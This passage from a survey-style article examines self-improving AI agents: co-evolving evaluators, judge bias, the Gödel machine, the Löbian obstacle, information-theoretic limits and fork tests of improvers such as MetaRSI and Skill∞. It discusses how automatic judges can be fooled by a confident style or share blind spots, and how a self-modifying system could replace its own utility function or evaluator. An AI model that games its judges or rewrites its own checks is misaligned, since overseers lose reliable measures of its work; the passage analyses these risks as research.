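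Erasing the scores directly addresses criterion drift, since a pass from a lenient reviewer isn't equivalent to a pass from a strict one. It also gives the new reviewer some influence. In a control run that kept the old scores, replacing the reviewer hardly changed the ranking of agents.

If evaluators could change at any time, the system might have to rescore its old work very often. With a limit of 1,000 new scores, repeating all the earlier ones after each new score would add about 500,000. The system therefore spaces its checkpoints further and further apart. If they come after 1, 2, 4, 8 scores and so on, the repeats total at most 1,023.

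### What the changing evaluators achieved

On DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks, the search used the benchmark's own tests and a code reviewer that evolved. The resulting coder passed 82.1 per cent of held-out tasks. A coder from HGM-H, a version of Hyperagents with the same search method but fixed evaluators, passed 75.0 per cent, and the plain model, GPT-6 Astra at the same low reasoning effort, passed 68.8 per cent. On Polyglot the gap was smaller, 71.7 per cent to 69.9 per cent, but the new system used fewer tokens, the units of text that determine the price of running a model.

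On DeepSWE, the two searches did about equally well for the same cost until HGM-H stopped finding better coders while the other search continued. In their blog post, Iacob and colleagues attribute such stalls to the ceiling of a fixed test. The DeepSWE scores point to a different explanation, because HGM-H's coder still failed a quarter of the held-out tasks, and the same kind of fixed test could detect a coder that failed fewer. The reviewer therefore probably helped by guiding the search better. The comparison can't separate the benefit of having a reviewer from the benefit of letting it evolve, which would take a third run with a frozen reviewer.

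Writing scientific papers is a harder case, because no benchmark scores a new paper directly. Iacob and colleagues had four automatic reviewers judge the papers. The table gives the percentage of each writer's papers that each reviewer accepted.

| Writer | Fixed-prompt reviewer | Hyperagents reviewer | HGM-H reviewer | Co-evolved reviewer | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HGM-H | 1 | 12 | 64 | 10 | 21.8 |
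| Co-evolved, similar cost | 2 | 43 | 81 | 29 | 38.8 |
| Co-evolved, best found | 5 | 40 | 86 | 31 | 40.5 |

The co-evolved writers still have a clear lead when the system's own reviewer is excluded, with means of 25.7 and 42.0 for the first two rows. But one reviewer accepted 1 per cent of the HGM-H writer's papers, while another accepted 64 per cent. All four reviewers are language models, and no human reviewer saw the papers.

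Automatic judges can also share a weakness. In a formula from Chen, Zhu and Zheng, b is the amount by which the judge used in the search overrates work, and λ is the share of this bias that also affects the judge used in the final test. On average, the final test overstates the true gain by λ times the rise in b. Suppose a confident style adds 20 percentage points to a writer's acceptance rate in the search without making its papers any better. If the final judge shares half of this bias, the final test will show a gain of 10 points where there was none. In the study of the model that judged its own answers, judges from other model families accepted some of the same wrong answers.

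In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, judges and agents share code. In the DeepSWE run, 83 per cent of the accepted edits changed code that the coder and the reviewer both use, and on Polyglot the figure was 90 per cent. Iacob and colleagues see this as an advantage, since one good edit can improve both, but one bad edit could also give both the same blind spot. On coding tasks the benchmark's tests would probably reveal it, but there are no such tests for papers.

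The results for mathematical proofs were close. On a scale from 0 to 7, the best co-evolved prover averaged 4.33, compared with 3.73 for HGM-H and 4.07 for a hand-designed prover. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.4. Without the system's own grader on the panel, the best co-evolved prover scores 4.03 and the hand-designed one 4.08. The hand-designed prover also earned full marks more often.

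The evaluators improved more clearly, at least on proofs. The co-evolved grader agreed with human marks more often than the fixed graders and HGM-H's best grader, and the search found it at a third of the cost.

### Who judges the new judge

If each new judge needs another judge to evaluate it, the series seems never to end. The Red Queen Gödel Machine ends it after one step with the anchor, which people chose. The system can't change the anchor or the code that runs the scoring.

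The argument is partly right, because the system still cannot rewrite one part of itself, the anchor. But the anchor's task is easier than that of the judge it replaces. A reviewer has to assess papers that nobody has seen before, while the anchor only has to show which of two reviewers makes fewer mistakes. Old papers with known decisions may be enough for that.

They are enough only if a reviewer that does well on old papers also does well on new ones. In the experiment, the HGM-H reviewer did well on the anchor but accepted AI-written papers between 1.42 and 1.91 times as often as human ones. Iacob and colleagues responded by collecting the AI-written papers that a displaced reviewer had accepted and rewarding new reviewers for rejecting them. The search then found a reviewer that accepted both kinds at similar rates. It was right about 80 per cent of the anchor papers, fewer than the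 lenient reviewer.

The improvement was beyond what the anchor could measure, but the idea for it came from the researchers. They chose equal acceptance rates as the goal, which is right only if the AI-written papers were as good as the human ones, and nobody checked whether they were. Iacob and colleagues accept that a fixed anchor limits the evaluator to what the anchor can already measure. They hope to add further goals and keep the anchor only as a guard against drift.

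Other systems let part of the judging change but keep the final decision fixed. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with a changing list of its own typical mistakes. A criterion joins the list if it helps to explain current failures, becomes inactive when those failures stop and can return if they recur. The list guides what the improver works on, but it is not used to decide which changes to keep. A new version must beat the old one by a set margin on separate tasks, under a fixed scoring method. On held-out tasks in five fields, the method averaged 53.7 per cent with one model, compared with 49.2 per cent for the best rival method. In *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), one model learns to write the marking criteria, and a second, frozen model decides whether each answer meets them.

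A system could also do without a fixed reference and let each judge approve the next, but small errors can then add up. If each new judge agrees with the previous one on 95 per cent of cases, the eleventh could disagree with the first on half of them. Of the 14 systems in the audit that change their own evaluator, eight have no reported fixed outside reference for those changes.

*Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this arrangement. Its system works on one task at a time, without right answers or benchmark scores, and revises both the agent and its evaluator as it goes. In one example, the agent fills in a budget spreadsheet. The first evaluator checks only that the expected labels and headings are there. A revised evaluator reads the cells and recalculates the totals, so it can catch errors the first would miss.

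Even here, some of the judging stays fixed. A reviewer with unchanging instructions compares the old and new evaluators' reports on the same work. It compares them in both orders, since language models can favour whichever report comes first, and the new evaluator replaces the old one only if it wins both times. The reviewer has no answer key, so it can identify the more thorough report but can't verify that it is right.

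Lin and colleagues measured how much the changing evaluator contributed. On 600 office tasks, the full system completed 37.0 per cent, and a version with a frozen evaluator completed 35.4 per cent. The difference is smaller than the typical variation between runs. On 97 banking tasks, the figures were 49.5 and 47.1 per cent. A different search method with access to the true benchmark scores completed 42.6 per cent of the office tasks and 56.4 per cent of the banking tasks. The methods differ in other ways too, but on both sets the one with the true scores beat the full system by more than twice as much as the full system beat the frozen version.

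## What logic and information theory allow

The evaluators described so far rely mainly on tests, which can give misleading results. If a program could prove that a change to itself would help, it could confirm the benefit before making the change. Logic limits what a program can prove about itself, and information theory limits what it can produce without outside help. These limits rule out less than they first appear to.

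### A program that uses its own source code

A program that rewrites itself seems to need a complete copy of itself inside itself. That copy would need another copy inside it, and so on without end. The way out is to store a description of one part and use it to rebuild the whole. An instruction in English can do the same:

Write the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

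Anyone who follows this instruction writes out the whole instruction, including the part in quotation marks. Programmers call a program that prints its own source code a quine.

The logician Stephen Kleene proved a far more general result, the second recursion theorem. Whatever a program can do with another program's source code, some program can do with its own. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) builds a theory of self-improvement on this theorem.

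For every computable procedure f that turns any program into a program, there is a program e that computes the same function as its transformed version, f(e). The two programs give the same outputs for the same inputs.

Suppose f turns any source text p into a program that prints the length of p. By the theorem, some program e behaves just like f(e), and f(e) prints the length of e. So e prints its own length. If f instead turns p into a program that prints an edited version of p, the same argument gives a program that prints an edited version of itself. Self-rewriting is therefore no paradox, even for a program that cannot look up its own code in a file. (The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents can, so they don't need the trick.)

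The theorem doesn't show that the edit will help, and it implies a limit on automatic improvement. If an automatic improver accepts any program and returns a revised one, then for some program the revised version computes exactly what the original did. So no such improver can give every program better answers. The limit is small, because the improver might still make that program faster, and the program might be one that nobody would want to improve.

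### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, set out the proof-based design that gave the Darwin Gödel Machine its name. The machine can rewrite any part of its own software, and it begins with four things:

- a problem solver, which acts on the world by whatever method its programmers chose;
- a proof searcher, which looks for useful rewrites and proofs about them;
- a set of axioms, which describe the hardware, the starting software, the costs and rewards, and whatever the programmers know about the environment;
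- a utility function u, such as the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life.

The proof searcher runs small programs that build proofs from the axioms. The only instructions that extend a proof add correct steps, so an invalid proof cannot arise. These small programs also write candidate rewrites. The machine carries out a rewrite when it finds a proof of this form, where t₁ is a moment slightly in the future:

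u(the machine switches at t₁) > u(the machine does not switch at t₁)

The right-hand side covers everything the machine would do if it didn't switch, including using any better rewrite it would find later. Suppose the machine has 1,000 hours left and earns 10 points an hour, and the axioms imply that it would find a rewrite after 100 hours that earns 15 points an hour. Not switching now is then worth 1,000 + 13,500 = 14,500 points. A rewrite that deletes the proof searcher to free memory and earns 12 points an hour is worth only 12,000, so it fails the condition. A rewrite that also earns 12 points an hour but keeps the searcher, and so still leads to the better rewrite after 100 hours, is worth 1,200 + 13,500 = 14,700 points and meets the condition.

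The machine can rewrite its proof searcher because the axioms describe the searcher's code, which lets the machine prove statements about it. Schmidhuber expects that the machine would usually only speed up parts of the searcher or change the order in which it tries proofs. In an environment where all it has to do for reward is keep pressing a lever, the machine might delete the searcher entirely. In theory, it could even replace its utility function, provided that the change was better according to the old one.

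This design needs no second improver to improve the first, because a proof that a rewrite is worth making covers the rewrite's effect on all later rewrites, including rewrites of the searcher. Schmidhuber describes this as collapsing all the levels of improvement into one.

### What "optimal" means, and why nobody has a working version

Schmidhuber proves that every rewrite the machine carries out is "globally optimal", meaning that making the rewrite now has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find an alternative. The result is relative to the chosen utility function, the axioms and the initial searcher. It assumes that the axioms are consistent, and relying on it in practice also requires them to be true of the actual machine and its surroundings.

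The machine has to ignore any improvement whose value it can't prove, so the result doesn't guarantee that it will become the best possible program, or even that it will ever change. Some improvements have no such proof, since Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Others have a proof that takes too long to find.

Time is the more immediate obstacle. The initial searcher tries every possible proof-building program and gives shorter ones a larger share of the time. If a suitable program needs s steps and gets a share P of the time, the searcher finds its proof within roughly s/P steps. The factor 1/P doesn't grow with the difficulty of the problem, so Schmidhuber can show that the method has the best possible order of growth. But for a program of 20 instructions chosen from a set of 32, the factor is 32²⁰, or about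 10³⁰. At a billion steps a second, that many steps would take about 40 trillion years. A successful rewrite could make the searcher much faster, but the initial searcher has to find it first.

Somebody also has to write the axioms, which is conceivable for a sorting program on known hardware. But nobody knows how to write axioms that would allow a proof about the lifetime reward of an agent that is built on a language model and works with people, so practical systems rely on tests.

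### The Löbian obstacle

A proof-based agent also has a problem that no amount of computing power can solve. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described it in 2013 and named it after the logician Martin Löb.

Suppose an agent, A₀, takes an action only if it can prove in a proof system T that the action is safe. It is deciding whether to build A₁, a faster agent that uses the same proof system and rule. Building A₁ is itself an action, so A₀ must first prove in T that building it is safe.

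1. A₀ cannot work out in advance everything that A₁ will do. If it could, it would hardly need a better successor. So it has to reason about A₁'s actions in general.
2. From A₁'s code, A₀ knows that A₁ will take an action b only if T proves that b is safe.
3. To conclude that b really is safe, A₀ needs the principle "if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe". It needs this for every b that A₁ might choose.
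4. A₀ accepts only what T proves, so T would have to prove this principle about its own proofs.
5. By Löb's theorem, if T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T already proves P. So A₀ can have the principle for a particular b only if it can prove directly that b is safe.

A₀ is therefore back to checking A₁'s possible actions one by one, which is the work it wanted A₁ to do.

When P is the false statement "0 = 1", Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which shows that a consistent system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. The principle "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" amounts to the claim that T never proves 0 = 1, which means that T is consistent. So if T is consistent, it cannot prove this principle.

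The general proof uses a sentence C, "If T proves C, then P", which refers to itself much as a quine does. The proof assumes that T proves □P → P, where □X means "T proves X".

1. If T proves C, then T proves □C → P, because that is what C states. T can also verify that it has proved C, so it proves □C, and therefore P. T can carry out this whole argument itself, so T proves □C → □P.
2. Combining this with □P → P, T proves □C → P.
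3. But □C → P is C, so T has proved C, and can verify that it has. T therefore proves □C.
4. From □C and □C → P, T proves P.

The obstacle also affects the Gödel machine. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of one of the proof searcher's subroutines is worthwhile. That may be true if the time saved goes to the problem solver. But if the benefit is to come from rewrites that the faster searcher will find, the machine has to show that those rewrites will be good, which generally requires it to rely on the soundness of its own proof system. His optimality theorem still holds, but it covers fewer rewrites than one might hope.

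A₀ cannot have a particular kind of guarantee, but this does not show that A₁ is dangerous or that A₀ cannot build it. Mathematicians similarly use arithmetic every day without a proof from within arithmetic that it is consistent.

### Ways round it and what they cost

The most direct solution is to give the successor a weaker proof system. A strong system T₁₀ can prove that the safety proofs of a weaker system T₉ are correct, T₉ can do the same for T₈, and so on. An agent using T₁₀ can then approve a successor using T₉. But each generation can prove less than the one before, and an agent using T₀ can't approve any successor. This is a serious drawback for a process meant to make successors more capable.

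Other proposals restrict the agent's environment. According to *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014), certain proof-based agents can approve successors similar to themselves if they can prove some basic properties of their environment. The paper shows that one such environment is a causal graph (a network of causes and effects) with a specific structure. An agent may be unable to prove these properties of an unfamiliar environment.

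In *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe*, Hibbard proposes keeping infinite sets out of the definitions. According to him, current physics allows the universe to hold no more than 10¹²⁰ bits. Gödel's and Löb's theorems concern systems that can express ordinary arithmetic, which has infinitely many numbers. In a finite world, a logical theory can be both consistent and complete, because one can in principle settle any statement by checking every case. But an agent that is small compared with its world could not finish checking.

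*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. Armstrong did not show that such agents would approve successors like themselves, but the paper sketches basic results of this kind for agents that maximize expected utility.

This route is closest to what engineers do, but it gives up certainty, and small errors can add up, as they do when each judge approves the next. If each approval carries an independent 1 per cent risk of passing a flawed successor, the chance of at least one in 100 generations is about 63 per cent. A chain of valid proofs from true axioms would avoid this risk, but no such chain can keep its full logical strength from one generation to the next.

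### How much a closed program can add

Another argument against self-improvement is that a program can't put out more than somebody put into it. This argument has a precise version for a deterministic program that gets no new input. The algorithmic information in a text x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. A million zeros contain very little algorithmic information, because one line of code prints them. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly contains about a million bits, because no program much shorter than that would print it.

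If a program p prints x, then K(x) ≤ K(p) + c, where c is a constant that depends only on the programming language. The shortest program that prints p has length K(p), and adding an instruction of length c to run its output gives a program that prints x.

Suppose program P₀ writes P₁, P₁ writes P₂ and so on, with no outside input. Anyone who has P₀ and the number n can reproduce Pₙ by running the chain for n rounds. So K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₀) + K(n) + c, where K is Kolmogorov complexity and c is a constant, and K(n) grows roughly as the logarithm of n. After a million rounds, the chain can add at most about 20 bits, the length of one million in binary, plus a small overhead. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang cite Matt Mahoney's 2010 model of self-improving programs for a logarithmic limit on growth.

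Algorithmic information doesn't measure how fast a program runs or how good its answers are, so a program that gains only twenty bits in a million rounds may still have improved substantially in speed or quality.

A program can write a much faster program that contains almost no new information. For example, a short program can test whether a number is prime by dividing it by every whole number from 2 up to its square root. For 999,983, which is prime, this takes 998 divisions. With a few extra lines, the program can test every number below a million and write a second program that stores the answers in a table, with one bit for each number. The second program needs only one look-up. It is about 125 kilobytes long, but its algorithmic information barely exceeds the first program's, because the first program and the extra lines are enough to produce it.

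A program can become more skilled without containing much more information. A short program that follows every possible game of chess to its end would play perfectly, so a complete table of perfect moves contains little more algorithmic information than the rules of chess. Nobody has such a table, because the search would take far too long. A program that found a faster way to choose good moves would play better than any existing program without containing much more information. It would need computing time, or a better way to use it. Yampolskiy (2015) analyses limits on computation, which restrict self-improving software more directly than limits on information do.

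The bound does rule out learning facts that the starting program does not determine. A closed program cannot discover how a coin landed or what a particular customer wants. Random numbers add algorithmic information, but the program cannot learn what the customer wants from them.

A language model also starts with a very large amount of information. A model with ten billion 16-bit weights can hold up to 160 billion bits. The bound therefore doesn't show that a loop around such a model is close to deriving everything that follows from the information in it.

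### The closed amplifier

In the MetaRSI project, Tan and colleagues go further than this bound and claim that every gain is imported. They base this on the three steps of their system: generating training data from its own attempts, editing its harness and training its weights. They call a system limited to these steps a "closed amplifier" and say it can do no better than the best arrangement of what it had at the start.

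If a model has never shown some ability, it may be unable to write reliable training examples for it. A wrong example can have exactly the same format as a correct one, so the model trains on both. Without an outside check, the model may learn its own mistakes.

The conclusion depends on what counts as information from outside the loop. Tan and colleagues treat a verifier's ruling as imported information, like a retrieved document or an instrument reading. Suppose a loop learns only whether each of 99 proposals passed a test. It takes in at most 99 bits, or about 12 bytes, but might end up with a far better program. Calling the whole gain "imported" would attribute it to those 12 bytes, when it came mostly from the model that wrote the proposals and the computer that tried them.

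If the verifier is a fixed program, the loop and the verifier can be treated as one system. The verifier's rulings then add no outside information, because the system computes them from what it already contains, yet the loop can improve exactly as much as before. For this combined system, the claim that every gain comes from outside is false unless an ability counts as present whenever some computation could produce it. By that definition, perfect chess is already present in the rules, and the limit set by what the system already contains could be higher than anything the loop will ever reach.

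Tan and colleagues state that their claim would be refuted if training on synthetic examples beyond the model's demonstrated abilities produced a measurable benefit. This test is useful, but which abilities a model demonstrates depends on how many attempts it gets. If a model succeeds at a task once in a thousand tries on average, it has about a 90 per cent chance of failing all of 100 attempts, but it will almost certainly succeed at least once in 10,000. An experiment would have to fix the number of attempts beforehand, because otherwise any success could be attributed to an ability the model already had.

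The gains from each round of MetaRSI shrink over time, which Tan and colleagues attribute to the loop drawing on a fixed stock. The pattern is consistent with their explanation, but the gains could also be shrinking because the test is running out of easy questions.

The narrower version of their claim is sound: a loop that lacks a fact about the world has to obtain it from the world.

### The introspection threshold

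Zhang, Yuan and Zhang argue that a system can sustain recursive self-modification on its own only if it can simulate itself well enough to evaluate and change its own workings. They call this ability "introspection" and the minimum required level the "introspection threshold".

In the late 1940s, John von Neumann asked how a machine could build another as complex as itself. His design has a constructor, a copier, a controller and a tape that describes all three. The controller has the copier duplicate the tape, has the constructor build a new machine from one copy, and attaches the other copy to the new machine. Von Neumann thought that machines below some critical size could build only simpler machines, while those above it could build machines as complex as themselves or more complex.

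Zhang, Yuan and Zhang replace construction with simulation. Their program reads its own source code x, runs it in a simulator f_T for at most T steps, scores the result with an evaluator V and edits the source with a modifier M. The edited program, x′ = M(V(f_T(x))), then does the same.

The recursion theorem shows that such a program can exist, but the paper's main equation does not describe it. If g stands for the three steps together, the equation is φ_ω = φ_g(ω), which means that the program ω and its modified successor g(ω) compute the same function. A theory of improvement needs the successor to compute a different function. This can be fixed by applying the theorem to a procedure that turns x into a program that prints g(x). The formal definitions in the paper's appendix already describe a program that outputs its successor.

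One of the main theorems, on completeness, states that such a program can reach any source code through a finite series of self-modifications. The proof uses an evaluator that accepts everything and a modifier that goes through all possible texts until it reaches the target. But the paper's definition requires each step to use the program's current modifier, so a program whose modifier always returns the source unchanged fits the definition and never changes. The proof supports only the weaker claim that, for any target, someone could choose components that would reach it. It doesn't address whether the steps along the way are improvements.

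A second theorem works in the other direction and comes closer to a threshold. It applies to any finite system that gets none of its code from outside, computes its own edits, and can write anything in any part of itself while leaving the rest unchanged. Such a system must contain a description of its whole working part and something that can interpret that description.

The proof considers the empty edit, which changes nothing. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang argue that the system has to write out its entire source to produce an unchanged successor, so it must contain a full description of that source. This is correct if every edit writes a complete new program. But an agent that alters one line of a file leaves the other lines in place and needs no description of them. The theorem therefore depends on an assumption about how the system makes its edits, which is not among its two stated hypotheses.

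Even if the theorem held without that condition, it would not establish a threshold for improvement, because it concerns the power to make every possible edit and a system can improve with much less. Hyperagents, for example, improved without access to their base model's weights. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang call the threshold a conjecture and say that meeting it would not guarantee better performance.

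The paper also uses Rice's theorem to rule out a perfect, universal evaluator. If a standard of performance depends only on which function a program computes, and some programs meet it and others don't, no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it meets the standard. This leaves room for proofs about particular programs and for tests that run for a limited time, which Zhang, Yuan and Zhang use in their own design. Schmidhuber had already pointed out that the infinite range of cases in Rice's theorem hardly matters for a machine with a limited life. The result also doesn't cover standards based on speed, because programs that compute the same function can run at different speeds, as the two sorting programs that took 4.2 and 2.5 seconds did.

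Zhang, Yuan and Zhang then review experiments on language models and conclude that today's models have only "quasi-introspection", meaning partial and unreliable knowledge of themselves. Binder and colleagues found that a model predicts its own behaviour better than a second model trained to predict it, which suggests some private access. But Song and colleagues found no such advantage in 21 models. The review measures how far models fall short of the definition, but does not test whether this prevents recursive improvement.

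Whether an agent gets its code "from outside" depends on where one draws the agent's boundary, as does whether help counts as outside help under Sunehag's criterion. An agent can usually open its harness files, and counting the file system as part of the agent doesn't change how good its next edit will be.

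## Tests of whether the improved system is a better improver

Experiments can measure how good an agent's next edit will be through a fork comparison between the agent and the improver it would replace. The transferred hyperagents won one such comparison, though much of their lead came from fixing an answer format. Three newer projects, AIDE², MetaRSI and Skill∞, compared improvers on agents that could already do some of the tasks. MetaRSI and Skill∞ found a better improver, while the AIDE² result was inconclusive.

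### The ignition test

In the main AIDE² run, the engineers' commercial agent was the improver throughout, so the rising grade is no evidence of how well an agent produced by the run would do as the improver. Srikanth and colleagues argue that diminishing returns can turn into accelerating ones only if a discovered agent runs the improvement loop better than the agent that discovered it. They would make a discovered agent the improver only after it had won this comparison, called the ignition test.

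All six runs began with the step-47 agent, AIDE₄₇, and lasted 50 steps. AIDE₄₇ was also the improver in three of them, so it started by rewriting a copy of itself. The commercial agent was the improver in the other three.

By the end, the best grades averaged 0.780 with AIDE₄₇ as the improver and 0.782 with the commercial agent. AIDE₄₇'s average curve came close to its final level after about 20 steps, and the commercial agent's after about 40. At face value, AIDE₄₇ needed half as many proposals to match the agent that produced it, which would be a recursive gain.

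Srikanth and colleagues don't claim this, and they call the result inconclusive. With only three runs on each side, even if all three AIDE₄₇ runs beat all three of the others, that would prove little, because it would happen by chance one time in 20 if the two improvers were equally fast.

The step counts are also hard to interpret, because each curve shows the best grade so far and its "final level" is whatever grade it ends at. An improver that finds two good rewrites by step 20 and then gets stuck will reach its final level at step 20. So will one whose agent gets a lucky grade at step 20, because every later proposal has to beat that grade. A fairer measure would count the steps each run takes to reach the same target, such as a grade of 0.775.

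The main run provides a rough check, because from step 47 onwards the commercial agent was also rewriting AIDE₄₇. The last accepted rewrite came 38 steps later, with a grade of 0.778. This fits the other three runs with the commercial agent, although in the main run the agent could also read the earlier attempts.

Srikanth and colleagues conclude that AIDE₄₇ was not obviously worse as an improver than the commercial agent, which took engineers two years to develop. This would be impressive if the loop had made AIDE₄₇ a good improver. But an improver's performance may depend mostly on the base model and little on the harness, in which case any reasonable harness would have tied. A third set of runs, with the original stripped-down agent as the improver, could have separated these explanations.

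The two jobs also differed. The loop had selected AIDE₄₇ for its skill at quick attempts on small tasks, but as an improver it had to manage attempts that took far longer to test (the main run averaged about one proposal every two hours).

### MetaRSI's fork

Tan and colleagues used MetaRSI to improve Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a model with published weights. A scheduler decides whether to write new training data, edit the harness or train the weights, and it can rewrite the instructions for each of these jobs. Each time the system releases or rejects a new version, a meta agent reads the record of the work that led to it and revises the scheduler's instructions. The model being improved plays all of these roles, so it gets no help from a stronger model.

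Tan and colleagues measured the average score on four benchmarks, two of practical computing tasks and two of science and mathematics questions. The starting system averaged 40.0, and the first term added 10.9 points. For the second term, they made two copies of the improved system. The original improver raised one copy's average by 4.9 points, while the improver with revised instructions raised the other's by 7.2. Each figure is an average over five runs.

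The revised improver gained 1.6 to 3.3 points more than the original on all four benchmarks. The largest difference, 3.3 points on the mathematics problems, is about two problems in 60. The consistent advantage across benchmarks makes luck a less likely explanation, though all four scores come from the same runs.

This is a proper fork comparison, and it supports the claim that the revision produced a better improver. It is weaker evidence that a system can keep improving its own improver, because the revision came from the meta agent, whose own instructions never change. The first fork would look the same if the meta agent were good at correcting a scheduler's early mistakes but could improve little after that.

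### Whether the separate budget is fair

For the second term, Tan and colleagues gave both improvers the same computing time and the same number of tokens and checks. Revising the improver drew on a separate meta budget.

Comparing the original and revised improvers on equal budgets is a fair test of whether the revised one does more with the same resources. To test whether revising the improver was a good use of resources, the comparison should also give the original improver the budget spent on the revision.

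The five-term results indicate roughly how many resources a revision would have to use to change the verdict. Without revisions, the system gained 20.7 points, including 10.9 in term one, 4.9 in term two and 0.7 in term five. That leaves 4.2 for terms three and four. Tan and colleagues report that the gain had fallen to 1.5 points or less by term four, so term three must have added at least 2.7. The original improver therefore added at least 7.6 points in terms two and three together, more than the 7.2 that the revised improver added in one term. If a revision used as many resources as a whole term, the system would have gained more by that point without it.

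Revision looks better over a longer period. The system needed four terms to gain 20 points without revisions and about two and a half with them. Two revisions therefore saved about a term and a half, so they are worthwhile if each uses less than three-quarters of the resources of a term. A revision is one agent reading a record and editing some instructions, while a term can include training runs and many rounds of testing. A revision probably uses well under three-quarters of a term's resources, so the separate budget is unlikely to explain the advantage.

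### Why the gains shrink

Over five terms, the system gained 26.2 points with revisions and 20.7 without. But the gain per term shrank in both cases, from 7.2 points in term two to 1.4 in term five with revisions, and from 4.9 to 0.7 without.

Some shrinkage in the gains is inevitable because no score can exceed 100. Dividing each gain by the points still missing beforehand helps test whether this ceiling explains all of the shrinkage. An improver slowed only by the ceiling would keep removing the same share of the remaining errors. The table shows this share for the terms with published averages. It includes a second experiment, in which six leading models improved their own harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks.

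| System | Term | Score before | Gain | Share of remaining errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original improver | 1 | 40.0 | 10.9 | 18% |
| Qwen, original improver | 2 | 50.9 | 4.9 | 10% |
| Qwen, revised improver | 2 | 50.9 | 7.2 | 15% |
| Qwen, original improver | 5 | 60.0 | 0.7 | 2% |
| Qwen, revised improver | 5 | 64.8 | 1.4 | 4% |
| Six leading models | 1 | 80.0 | 7.3 | 37% |
| Six leading models | 2 | 87.3 | 2.8 | 22% |
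| Six leading models | 3 | 90.1 | 1.2 | 12% |

The share of remaining errors removed falls every time, so the ceiling at 100 explains only part of the shrinking gains. The ceiling matters most for the six leading models, which started at 80. If they had kept removing 37 per cent of their remaining errors, they would have gained 4.6 points in the second term and 2.9 in the third, instead of 2.8 and 1.2. The ceiling can hardly explain Qwen's results, because Qwen still failed about a third of the time at the end of the better path.

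Tan and colleagues say that the leading models' gains depend on how much of the harness is still worth editing. The two models with the lowest starting scores kept the largest share of their first gain in the second term (43 and 63 per cent, compared with 26 to 39 per cent for the others). The experiment had no runs with an unrevised improver, so it can't show whether any of the six models became better at improving.

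The remaining errors may also be harder to fix. Some tasks may be beyond the base model in any harness, which would put the highest achievable score below 100. The Qwen results fit this fairly well. Without revisions, the gain roughly halves each term after the second, and if this continued, the score would level off at about 61 or 62. With revisions, the gains shrink a little more slowly, and the score would level off at about 68. These projections are based on very few data points, but they suggest that the revisions raised the score at which progress stops as well as the speed of reaching it.

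After the second term, the two paths are no longer a fork, because each improver is working on a different system. The revised improver kept gaining more than the other even though it started each term from a higher score, which counts in its favour. Its changes also lasted longer, with 68 per cent of its accepted edits to the operators' instructions still in place a term later, compared with 38 per cent of the other improver's. The paths can't show whether the later revisions helped, because a run with only one revision, after the first term, might have done just as well.

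### A skill for improving skills

Skill∞ has a simpler design. A skill here is a folder of instructions, scripts and reference files for one kind of job. An agent sees each skill's name and description and opens the folder if it expects the skill to help.

In *Skill∞*, Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026) wrote the procedure for improving skills as a skill itself, called the meta-skill. An agent following the meta-skill tries some tasks with the current version of an ordinary skill and works out why attempts failed. It then writes one or two new versions and tests them. A separate reviewer checks each version, and the agent chooses which one to continue from.

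The agent can also use the meta-skill, which is its procedure for improving skills, to revise the meta-skill itself. It then follows the latest version it has chosen, so each revision guides the next. The meta-skill's score is the average gain in pass rate when an agent uses it to improve several ordinary skills. If three skills rise from 40, 50 and 60 per cent to 50, 55 and 75, the gains are 10, 5 and 15 points and the score is 10. The agent can rewrite every part of the meta-skill, including how it chooses between versions, but it can't change the scoring.

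Tao and colleagues compared the refined meta-skill with the original. Agents used each to build skills for 83 tasks, starting from the same nearly blank template and writing at most four new versions per skill. Agents passed 60.7 per cent of attempts with skills from the refined meta-skill, 55.9 per cent with skills from the original, 56.4 per cent with skills written by people, and 45.5 per cent with no skill.

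This is another fork comparison, and it covers a wide range of work. The gain of 4.8 points equals about four tasks in 83. It was uneven across fields: the pass rate rose by 24 points in mathematics, 22 in media production and 11 in software engineering, but fell by 3 to 5 points in cybersecurity, natural science and industrial tasks. Mathematics has only five tasks, so its figure could easily change in a larger test.

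Tao and colleagues attribute the improvement to a stricter standard of evidence that the agent wrote into the meta-skill. Under the new standard, a fix is confirmed only if the agent gets further on the problem the fix targets, and mentioning the problem in the revised skill isn't enough. A rule like this could plausibly help with almost any kind of skill.

The paper also reports that refining the meta-skill took about as many tokens as improving eleven ordinary skills. Spread over 83 skills, this adds about 13 per cent to the tokens used for each. The same tokens could have gone to a longer search with the original meta-skill. On a selected group of tasks where the search worked well, the pass rate rose from 47.5 per cent with one new version to 82.5 per cent with eight, or about 12 points for each doubling of the token budget. At that rate, a budget 13 per cent larger would add about two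 points, and probably less on the full set of tasks. By this rough estimate, refining the meta-skill was the better use of the tokens.

The comparison shows that the refined meta-skill is better at improving ordinary skills, but it doesn't test whether the refined version is better at improving meta-skills, which matters most for recursion. Tao and colleagues could test this by having two agents improve the original meta-skill, one guided by the original version and the other by the refined one.

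### More attempts instead of a better harness

All these experiments measure an improver by the agents or skills it produces, so they depend on those products really being better. A new harness can raise a score by making the agent try more often, which doesn't require an improver.

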